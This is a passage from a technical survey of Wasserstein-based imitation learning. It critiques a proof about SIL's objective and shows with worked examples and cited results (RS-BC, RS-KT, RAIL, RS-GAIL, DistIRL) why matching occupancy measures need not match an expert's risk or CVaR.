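$$-H(\pi) + \psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_{\pi_E}), \qquad \psi^*(z) = \max_c\Big(\sum_{s,a} z(s,a)\,c(s,a) - \psi(c)\Big).$$

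The function ψ* is the convex conjugate of ψ, and it measures the difference between the occupancy measures. Deriving a particular imitation method from this result requires a regulariser whose conjugate is the method's distance. *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes GAIL's regulariser as a sum over the expert's occupancy measure that does not involve the learner's.

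Papagiannis and Li choose

$$\psi_W(r) = -W^{\beta}(\rho_\pi,\rho_{\pi_E})_{c_w} + \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho_{\pi_E}}[r],$$

where r is a reward. This regulariser contains the learner's own occupancy measure, and even the Sinkhorn distance that the proposition is supposed to produce. Substituting it into the conjugate gives

$$\sum_{s,a}(\rho_\pi-\rho_{\pi_E})\,r + W^{\beta} - \sum_{s,a}(\rho_\pi-\rho_{\pi_E})\,r = W^{\beta}.$$

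The reward terms cancel and leave the Sinkhorn distance, which the proof then maximises over the cost network's weights. The calculation uses no property of that distance, so the same steps would appear to prove that inverse reinforcement learning minimises any quantity put in its place, even a constant. The proposition therefore restates SIL's objective rather than deriving it.

A regulariser has to be fixed before anyone evaluates its conjugate. If ψ_W contained one policy's occupancy measure and fixed network weights, its conjugate would be infinite for every policy with a different occupancy measure, and training could return only the policy it started from. SIL's rewards also depend on the transport plan and so on the whole episode, whereas the theorem is about functions of one state and action. A smaller problem is that Papagiannis and Li replace costs with rewards but still evaluate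 the conjugate at ρ_π − ρ_{π_E}. With rewards the order should be reversed, but the terms then add instead of cancelling. Changing the sign of the reward terms in the regulariser would correct this.

Xiao and colleagues had already shown how to do the derivation properly for W1. Their regulariser is

$$\psi(c) = \max_{\rho}\Big(\sum_{s,a} c\,(\rho-\rho_{\pi_E}) - W_1(\rho,\rho_{\pi_E})\Big),$$

where the maximum runs over all occupancy measures that some policy could produce. Once the expert is fixed, this depends on the cost c alone. Its conjugate is W1 because W1 is a convex function of the learner's occupancy measure. The same construction would work for SIL in a finite environment. For each setting of the network the Sinkhorn distance is convex in the learner's occupancy measure, and the maximum of convex functions is convex.

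We would still learn little about the expert from a corrected proof, because the construction works for any well-behaved convex measure of difference. A corrected proof would not mean that SIL assumes the expert chooses paths by the exponential rule. The error does not affect SIL's results, because the algorithm never computes the regulariser.

### What PWIL and SIL still assume

The ground cost has to measure differences that matter. Dadashi and colleagues "assume the existence of a metric" before deriving PWIL's reward. With SIL, the user chooses a network and a training procedure instead of a metric, and these determine which differences the learned cost can measure.

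The demonstrations must also cover the situations the learner will meet. If a driver slows down in fog but every recording comes from a clear day, neither the distance nor the guarantee shows that the learner should slow down in fog.

Finally, the learner must be able to reproduce the expert's behaviour in the same environment. Swamy and colleagues explicitly assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy. The learner can match the expert's average return even if the expert uses memory. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, note that for every policy, some Markov policy has the same occupancy measure, though its risk may differ.

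Differences in strength or information between the expert and the learner are more serious. Suppose an expert robot jumps across a one-metre gap, but the learner's motors are only strong enough for a 90-centimetre jump. If the learner runs up and falls in, it matches half of the demonstration exactly and ends up a few metres from the remaining steps. It could complete the task by taking a bridge far to one side, but it might then be farther from the demonstration throughout, so the closest match can be the attempt that fails.

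The main experiments did not test this assumption. On the locomotion tasks, the experts controlled the same simulated bodies as the PWIL and SIL agents and had trained with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm.

### Copied faults and missing goals

Under a smooth reward, the bound on expected return means that a learner close to the expert cannot do much worse or much better than the expert. If the expert is the hesitant robot, with an expected return of 1, a learner that always goes forward earns 2. Its distance from the expert is still 5/16, so a method that minimises the occupancy distance penalises the improvement.

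Scoring single episodes complicates this, because it can favour dropping the expert's less common behaviour, regardless of how good that behaviour is. If turning back is a fault that the expert shows in only 10 per cent of episodes, PWIL's transport cost may favour never turning back, but it would favour always turning back if the expert did so in 90 per cent of episodes.

A method that infers a reward can improve on the expert by design. In the example with one turn in ten, the maximum-entropy model assigned the goal a reward of about 1.1 per step. An agent that maximises this reward always goes forward and spends two steps at the goal, while the expert averages 1.8. This is an improvement only if the turns are mistakes. If the expert had returned to the depot to recharge, and the features did not record the battery level, the agent would eventually run out of power. PWIL does not assume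 that the expert was trying to achieve anything, so it has no basis for distinguishing mistakes from intentional actions.

PWIL also doesn't infer a goal that an agent could pursue when the environment changes. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a reward function as a compact account of preferences that can transfer to another agent, or to a problem with additional states. Suppose someone moves the robot's goal to another room. An agent with the reward "1 for each step at the goal" can retrain and find the new route. PWIL's demonstrations still place half of their mass at the old location, so its reward sends the robot there. Dadashi and colleagues acknowledge that inverse reinforcement learning generalises to different dynamics and can recover a near-optimal agent from suboptimal demonstrations.

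WAIL's test function shows how to reduce the current difference between learner and expert. It doesn't supply a goal either, although Xiao and colleagues interpret it as a reward. Once the two occupancy measures match, every test function gives a difference of zero, including a constant one, which would give an agent in a new environment nothing to learn from. Similarly, SIL's cost network sets the cost of moving from one state-action pair to another, but it gives no reward without the expert's demonstrations.

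## Why matched distributions do not guarantee matched risk

When the reward is smooth, a small transport distance limits how much the learner's expected return can differ from the expert's. Two agents with the same expected return can still differ in risk, because one may perform acceptably in every episode while the other alternates between excellent and disastrous episodes.

The return distribution, which is the probability distribution of an episode's total reward, describes this difference. Its variance is the average squared distance of the return from its mean, and it treats good and bad surprises alike. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, looks only at the bad end. CVaR at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes:

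$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} q(u)\,du,$$

where q(u) is the return that separates the worst fraction u of episodes from the rest. At α = 1, CVaR is the expected return. As α shrinks, it approaches the worst possible return.

### Two robots with the same occupancy measure

A delivery robot makes two stops. At the first stop, it receives a parcel with probability 1/2. At the second, it chooses whether to take one. Each parcel earns a reward of 1, and the robot's state at the second stop does not record whether it already has a parcel. The expert takes a parcel at the second stop only if it received none at the first, while the learner flips a coin to decide whether to take one.

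| | Expert | Coin-flipping learner |
|---|---|---|
| Return | always 1 | 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 |
| Expected return | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 0 | 1/2 |
| CVaR at 25 per cent | 1 | 0 |

Both robots have the same occupancy measure, with weight 1/4 on each of four possibilities: receiving a parcel at the first stop, receiving none there, taking one at the second stop, and leaving it. The distance between the occupancy measures is therefore zero, but the return distributions differ. Turning the learner's return distribution into the expert's means moving a quarter of the mass from 0 to 1 and another quarter from 2 to 1, so W1 between them is 0.5.

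Scoring single episodes, as PWIL and SIL do, does not distinguish the two robots either. Suppose the two possibilities at the same stop are 1 apart and possibilities at different stops are 2 apart. PWIL compares each episode with pooled demonstrations that contain all four possibilities equally. Whatever happens at a stop, half of that step's mass is matched exactly and the other half moves a distance of 1. Each step adds 0.25 to the transport distance, for a total of 0.5 per episode, so both robots earn the same reward.

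SIL compares each episode with one random demonstration. The cost is 0 if the two episodes agree at both stops, 0.5 if they agree at one, and 1 if they agree at neither. A copy of the expert agrees with the demonstration at both stops or at neither, with equal probability. The coin-flipper agrees at each stop half of the time, independently. Both robots therefore have an average cost of 0.5. Retraining the cost network cannot make these averages differ as long as the plan matches first stops with first stops and second stops with second stops. OT-GAN's correction would give both robots a value of zero, because two random episodes of the coin-flipper are 0.5 apart on average, as are two of the expert's.

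More data or a better training algorithm would not help a learner with a Markov policy. If it takes the second parcel with probability p, its return is 0 with probability (1 − p)/2, 1 with probability 1/2, and 2 with probability p/2. The distance to the expert's return distribution is (1 − p)/2 + p/2, which is 0.5 for every p. Lazzati and Metelli use this construction, with an extra initial step, to prove that a history-dependent expert's return distribution can be at least 0.5 away from that of every Markov policy, even in a three-step episode.

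### When matching is enough

However, if the learner and the expert both follow Markov policies that do not change over time, and their occupancy measures match exactly, their return distributions also match.

The occupancy measure determines such a policy in every state it visits, so two such policies with equal occupancy measures have the same action probabilities in all the states they reach. The starting states and transitions are also the same, so every possible episode has the same probability under both policies. The variance, the CVaR at every level and all other features of the return distribution are therefore the same, whatever the reward.

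The parcel example violates the condition because the expert remembers the first stop. A policy that changes with time can violate it too. Suppose a task has one state and two steps, with a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right. An expert that always goes left and then right has a return of 1 every time. A policy that flips a coin at each step has the same occupancy measure, averaged over the two steps, but its return can be 0, 1 or 2. Scoring single episodes does help here. If left and right are at distance 1, a copy of the expert has a transport cost of 0 in both PWIL and SIL, while the coin-flipping policy averages 0.25. Lazzati and Metelli avoid the problem in their theory by defining a separate occupancy measure for each time step.

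The exception is relevant to the main PWIL and SIL experiments because their experts were agents trained with standard reinforcement learning, which normally produces Markov policies. An exact match on those tasks would also have reproduced the expert's risk. The exception may not cover human demonstrators, such as those in PWIL's door-opening task. Lazzati and Metelli cite robotics research that attributes some of the history dependence in human demonstrations to partial observability, where the recorded state leaves out something the person knew.

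### Why risk-averse experts depend on history

The expert in the parcel example makes a questionable choice, since always taking a parcel at the second stop would give it a return of 1 or 2. But the choices of an expert with sensible preferences can also depend on history.

Suppose the first step of a task gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a safe action that gives 1 and a gamble that gives 0 or 3 with equal probability. The gamble has the higher average reward, 1.5, but it can leave the agent with no reward.

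| Behaviour at the second step | Expected return | CVaR at 25 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Always play safe | 2 | 1 |
| Always gamble | 2.5 | 0 |
| Gamble only after receiving 2 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Gamble half of the time, regardless | 2.25 | 0.5 |

An expert who wants the highest expected return without letting CVaR fall below 1 should gamble only after receiving 2, because even a failed gamble then leaves it with 2. If the state at the second step does not record the first payment, a Markov policy has to gamble with the same probability whatever that payment was. Any gambling then lowers its CVaR below 1, so it has to play safe every time to meet the same condition.

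The last row shows the Markov policy with the same occupancy measure as this expert. It has the same expected return but half the CVaR.

More generally, CVaR depends on the total return, so whether a risk is acceptable depends on how much reward the agent has already collected. Lazzati and Metelli cite earlier proofs that the best policy for CVaR generally has to depend on this collected reward as well as the current state. A Markov policy can be enough if the state already includes the collected reward, for example as a bank balance in some financial tasks.

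A user of PWIL or SIL could apply the same idea by adding the relevant history to the points that the transport plan compares. If the robot's state at the second stop recorded whether it already had a parcel, the occupancy measures would differ, because the coin-flipper would sometimes take a second parcel and the expert never does. But the user would have to know which part of the history matters to the expert.

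### One crash in a hundred episodes

In practice, imitation never produces an exact match, and a near-match can still carry a large risk, even when both policies are Markov. Suppose an expert driver earns a reward of 1 in each of 100 steps. One learner drives identically, except that it crashes at the start of one episode in 100 and earns nothing in that episode. Another learner never crashes but always drives at a distance of 0.01 to one side of the expert's path. The reward falls by 1 per unit of distance from the expert's states, and the crashed state is at distance 1.

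| | Expert | Rare crash | Constant offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 between occupancy measures | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Expected return | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| CVaR at 5 per cent | 100 | 80 | 99 |
| CVaR at 1 per cent | 100 | 0 | 99 |

Neither W1 nor the expected return distinguishes the two learners, but the crash takes up the entire worst 1 per cent of episodes.

PWIL's exponential reward makes this worse because it flattens at large distances. If the distances in the example are in PWIL's units, the constant offset lowers every reward by 4.9 per cent, while the crash lowers the average by only 1 per cent, so the learner that crashes gets a higher average reward.

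Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved more generally that if the occupancy measures are within a Wasserstein distance δ of each other, the worst-case difference in CVaR at level α is at least δ/α, even for a cost with a slope of at most 1. Their occupancy measure sums over time steps instead of averaging, so δ is 1 in the crash example. Ignoring discounting, δ/α is then 1/0.01 = 100, which is the difference in the last row of the table.

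The theorem gives only a lower bound on the worst case over environments, policies and costs, so the true worst case may be larger, though a particular learner may do much better. In the parcel example with a history-dependent expert, the CVaR difference is 1 even though the distance is zero.

### A lower bound on the worst episodes

PWIL and SIL score single episodes, so their distances give some information about bad episodes. A lower bound on CVaR follows from the definitions in a few steps, but the derivation is not in either paper.

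Suppose that every episode lasts T steps, that the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, and that the demonstrations have a mean return of Ḡ. Let μ be the episode distribution of one learner episode, G its return, and ν the pooled demonstrations. The argument that bounds expected return also applies to this one episode:

$$G \;\ge\; \bar G - T L\, W_1(\mu,\nu).$$

Now average both sides over the worst fraction α of the learner's episodes. The left side becomes CVaR. On the right, suppose the distance averages ε over all episodes. Distances are never negative, so even if the worst episodes account for all of it, they average at most ε/α. Therefore

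$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \;\ge\; \bar G - \frac{T L\,\varepsilon}{\alpha}.$$

PWIL's greedy cost is at least W1, so the bound also holds with the average greedy cost in place of ε. For SIL, ε is the average distance between a learner episode and a random demonstration, and L refers to the current learned cost.

In the crash example, ε is 0.01, and the bound equals the learner's CVaR, which is 80 at the 5 per cent level and 0 at the 1 per cent level. In many other cases, the bound is uninformative. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can be negative, so a bound below zero adds nothing. With L = 1 and α = 0.05, the bound is useful only if the average distance is below 0.05. For the expert that goes left in half of its episodes and right in the other half, even a faithful copy has an average distance of 0.5. For the two parcel robots, the bound at the 25 per cent level is 1 − 2 × 0.5/0.25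 = −3.

Measuring the distance in the farthest episodes gives a tighter result. If the farthest fraction α of episodes has an average distance of ε_α, the same derivation gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \;\ge\; \bar G - T L\,\varepsilon_\alpha.$$

Every episode of the parcel robots is at distance 0.5, so the bound rises to 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, which is exactly the coin-flipper's CVaR. The expert's CVaR is 1, but the two robots have identical distances, so no bound that uses only those distances could be higher.

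Both versions leave out one of the most common failures in locomotion, a fall that ends the episode early. After such a fall, PWIL's greedy plan is no longer a complete coupling, and the return is no longer T times the average reward. One remedy is to treat the fallen state as lasting until the time limit, as Dadashi and colleagues did with the open-door state.

The bound also compares the learner with the demonstrations' mean return, not with the expert's CVaR. A small ε means that every kind of episode that occurs often has a return close to that mean, which makes the learner predictable, but it may not resemble the expert. If the right side gives a reward of 1 per step and the left side gives none, the left-right expert has a return of 0 or T. PWIL gives its lowest cost to a learner that visits both sides in every episode, whose return is always T/2 and so has none of the variance of the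 expert's. A user who wants a cautious agent may welcome this, but the learner has not imitated the expert's attitude to risk.

Demonstrations can also hide a risk that the expert took. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2026) includes a test task of this kind. The demonstrator chose a risky action twice, then acted safely, and by luck never fell into an inescapable trap. The learner has to match the occupancy of this one episode, measured by squared distance. Copying the risky choices will sometimes land it in the trap, far from the demonstration, while avoiding them lets it match only the less risky part. An average distance weighs the trap only by its probability, whereas ε_α would give it far more weight.

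### Matching the return distribution

Lazzati and Metelli propose to match the expert's returns directly, by minimising W1 between the learner's return distribution and the expert's. The learner may use a history-dependent policy. This W1 compares total rewards, which are single numbers, so it needs no ground cost between states and actions. However, the learner has to know the expert's reward, which ordinary imitation learning does not require.

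A small distance between two return distributions limits how much their risk measures can differ, as well as their means. If the W1 distance is W and returns lie between 0 and H, where H is the number of steps, then the expected returns differ by at most W, the CVaRs at level α by at most W/α, and the variances by at most 4HW. The CVaR bound holds because returns are single numbers, so W is the area between the two quantile curves q(u) for u from 0 to 1, and CVaR uses only the part from 0 to α, divided by α. In the parcel example, W is 0.5, so the CVaRs at the 25 per cent level can differ by at most 2, and they actually differ by 1.

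This bound has the same 1/α factor as the PWIL bound. But W can reach zero whatever the expert's return distribution, even if the expert gambles, whereas PWIL's average distance can stay large even for a perfect copy of the expert.

Lazzati and Metelli also explain why they do not use total variation, which compares probabilities value by value. They construct a problem where every trajectory has its own return, so matching the probabilities of returns means matching the probabilities of whole trajectories. With S states, an average error of at least 1/(2e), or about 0.18, can remain even after (S − 1)^(H−1) − 1 demonstrations. W1 avoids this exponential growth because shifting probability between nearly equal returns changes it only slightly.

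They next look for a manageable set of history-dependent policies, since a policy that depended on every detail of the past would need too much memory. They prove that it is enough for the policy to depend on the current state, the time step and the reward collected so far. Grouping the expert's histories by these three things and averaging the expert's action probabilities within each group gives a policy with exactly the expert's return distribution, even if the expert's actions depended on much more of the past.

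The number of possible reward totals can still be exponential in the episode length H. Lazzati and Metelli therefore round the reward at each step to a multiple of θ. This adds an error of at most Hθ and reduces the number of totals to about H/θ.

They turn this into two algorithms. RS-BC, for risk-sensitive behaviour cloning, needs no interaction with the environment and no model of it. It counts how often the expert took each action in each combination of state, time step and rounded reward total, and uses these frequencies as its policy. To reach an error of ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs a number of demonstrations of order

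$$\frac{S H^6 \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^3}\Big(A + \ln\frac1\delta\Big),$$

up to further logarithmic factors, where A is the number of actions.

RS-KT also uses the transition probabilities, which it assumes are known. It estimates the expert's return distribution from the demonstrations and then solves a linear program for the policy whose return distribution is closest. It needs only about

$$\frac{H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac1\delta$$

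demonstrations, however many states and actions there are, because it only has to estimate a distribution on a line. With 300 states, five actions, five steps and ε = 0.1, the main terms are about 23 billion for RS-BC and 2,500 for RS-KT. These are upper bounds without their constants and logarithms, and the paper does not prove that RS-BC needs anywhere near so many.

Lazzati and Metelli tested the methods on batches of 50 small random environments, with three sets of demonstrations for each environment. The baselines were ordinary behavioral cloning and MIMIC-MD, an imitation method that also uses the transition probabilities. The table gives the average W1 distance between the learner's and expert's return distributions in environments with two states, two actions and five steps.

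| Expert and rounding | Demonstrations | RS-BC | RS-KT | Cloning | MIMIC-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| history-dependent, θ = 0.05 | 20 | 0.081 | 0.095 | 0.099 | 0.127 |
| | 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| history-dependent, θ = 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.022 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| Markov, θ = 0.05 | 20 | 0.102 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.132 |
| | 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.005 |

The two baselines stop improving at 0.068 when the expert is history-dependent, because their policies are Markov. This is much less than the 0.5 in the parcel example and about 1.4 per cent of the maximum return of 5, so the typical loss on random problems is modest. It could still correspond to a CVaR difference of up to 0.068/0.05 = 1.36 at the 5 per cent level. When the expert is Markov, ordinary cloning does best and does not require the reward. Coarse rounding hurts RS-KT far more than RS-BC.

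In an environment with 300 states and five actions, RS-BC still had an error of 0.166 after 10,000 demonstrations, and cloning had an error of 0.174. For RS-KT, the researchers skipped the slow linear program and measured only the error in the method's estimate of the expert's return distribution, which was at most 0.008. The complete method's error should therefore be at most 0.016.

If the reward is unknown, the learner has to match the return distribution under every possible reward. This requires on the order of SAH³/ε² demonstrations, again up to logarithmic factors. But the result assumes a procedure that solves the resulting optimisation problem, and Lazzati and Metelli have no practical algorithm for it. Their methods also work only with finite sets of states and actions, and they did not test the methods on real data. Return-distribution matching is therefore not yet an alternative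 for a robot with continuous states and an unknown reward, the setting for which PWIL and SIL were designed.

### Adding the tail to adversarial imitation

Earlier researchers tried to control risk without knowing the reward. In *RAIL*, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) observed that the worst episodes of GAIL's agents were often worse than those of their experts. Their method, risk-averse imitation learning, adds a CVaR term to GAIL's objective. This term penalises the average cost of the worst 10 per cent of episodes, where an episode's cost is the sum of the discriminator's outputs over its steps.

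The table shows the average real return of the worst 10 per cent of episodes, with the paper's costs negated so that higher is better.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −6.34 | −13.25 | −9.41 |
| Hopper | 2,675 | 1,348 | 3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,357 | 2,221 | 2,946 |
| Walker | 2,311 | 3,359 | 3,940 |
| Humanoid | 4,591 | 1,299 | 4,640 |

RAIL did better than GAIL on all five tasks, but each figure comes from only 50 episodes and averages about five of them. RAIL also had a better tail than the expert on three tasks, so it did not reproduce the expert's risk. Santara and colleagues wanted to lower tail risk whatever the expert's preferences were, not to match the expert's risk.

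Lacotte and colleagues used the same GAIL code and did not find such poor tails. They consider this unsurprising, because the simulated tasks are deterministic and the policy is the only source of randomness. They also point out that RAIL compares the learner's worst episodes with the expert's average behaviour, so the expert's risk is not part of the objective. They add that one of the published gradient formulas seems to be wrong.

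Their own method, risk-sensitive GAIL (RS-GAIL), aims for a low expected cost and a CVaR at least as good as the expert's. It rewrites CVaR as an ordinary average over reweighted episodes. At α = 0.3, the worst 30 per cent of episodes get about 3.3 times their normal weight, and the others get none. Reweighting the episodes changes the occupancy measure, so RS-GAIL compares a set of reweighted occupancy measures for the learner with a corresponding set for the expert. One version uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the other uses W1 in its dual form, and both train a network adversarially.

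Lacotte and colleagues added randomness to four control tasks and gave every method 100 demonstrations, because only the worst episodes carry information about the tail. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, they measured these returns over 10 random seeds:

| Method | Expected return | CVaR at 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 333 | 294 |
| GAIL | 296 | 109 |
| RAIL | 315 | 163 |
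| RS-GAIL, Jensen-Shannon version | 319 | 208 |
| GAIL with W1 | 275 | 30 |
| RS-GAIL, W1 version | 282 | 59 |

GAIL reached 89 per cent of the expert's expected return but only 37 per cent of its CVaR. With W1 in place of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, it reached 83 per cent of the expected return and 10 per cent of the CVaR. This is direct evidence that a Wasserstein-based imitator can perform nearly as well as the expert on average but far worse in its bad episodes. The result does not transfer directly to PWIL or SIL, because the W1 version of GAIL trains a test function adversarially. Lacotte and colleagues suspect that small networks and narrow limits on their weights reduced the performance of the W1 versions.

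RS-GAIL's advantage was smaller elsewhere. On Hopper, its CVaR was 5,202, compared with 5,141 for RAIL and 4,913 for GAIL, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The differences became statistically significant only when the researchers averaged over the 10 best of the last 100 policies. On Pendulum, no method came close to the expert.

The design of the Hopper and Walker tests also favours imitation in general. The researchers trained the experts without randomness and then added noise to the costs, with more noise in regions the experts rarely visited. A learner could therefore reduce its risk by staying where the expert had been.

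Lazzati and Metelli raise two further objections to both methods. Matching the mean and the CVaR at one level determines only a small part of the return distribution, and the Markov policies both methods produce may be unable to reach the expert's CVaR.

### Inferring a random reward

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2025) assumes that the reward for a given state and action is itself random, and tries to infer its whole distribution from recordings of an expert. The method, DistIRL, uses first-order stochastic dominance. One return distribution dominates another if, for every threshold, its probability of giving a return at or below that threshold is no greater. Anyone who prefers more reward to less would then choose the dominant distribution, whatever their attitude to risk. DistIRL looks for a reward distribution under which the expert's returns come as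 close as possible to dominating the learner's, and trains the policy to do well on a chosen risk measure, usually CVaR at 5 per cent.

In a small grid world, the expert chose a reliable goal over one with a variable reward in nine of ten demonstrations. DistIRL inferred that the other goal's reward had a high variance, but a Bayesian method that matched only the mean did not. Wu and colleagues also tested DistIRL on control tasks with rare penalties. In one of them, HalfCheetah, each step taken too fast had a 10 per cent chance of a 70-point penalty. Given 10 demonstrations from a risk-averse expert, DistIRL averaged a return of 3,469, compared with 3,540 for the expert and 2,828 for cloning.

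These averages do not show how well DistIRL handled the worst episodes. For HalfCheetah, Wu and colleagues also plotted the returns of 200 episodes, and DistIRL's distribution was closer to the expert's than the mean-matching method's was. The user still has to choose the risk measure, since DistIRL does not learn it from the demonstrations. Its policy also depends only on the current state, so it could not copy the expert with the parcels.

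### Missing measurements for PWIL and SIL

None of these studies measured the variance or CVaR of PWIL's or SIL's returns. RAIL and RS-GAIL predate both methods. Lazzati and Metelli list PWIL as a method that matches occupancy measures but did not include it in their simulations. Wu and colleagues compared DistIRL only with other methods that learn from recordings.

The main results for PWIL and SIL are average returns. Papagiannis and Li also report standard deviations, including the large one for SIL on Humanoid with eight demonstrations, but a standard deviation cannot show whether a few episodes failed completely or returns varied moderately across most episodes.

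PWIL's test runs of 10 episodes are enough to estimate an average but not the frequency of a rare failure. An agent that crashes in one episode out of 100 has a 90 per cent chance of completing 10 test episodes without a crash. Seeing at least one crash with 95 per cent probability takes about 300 episodes.
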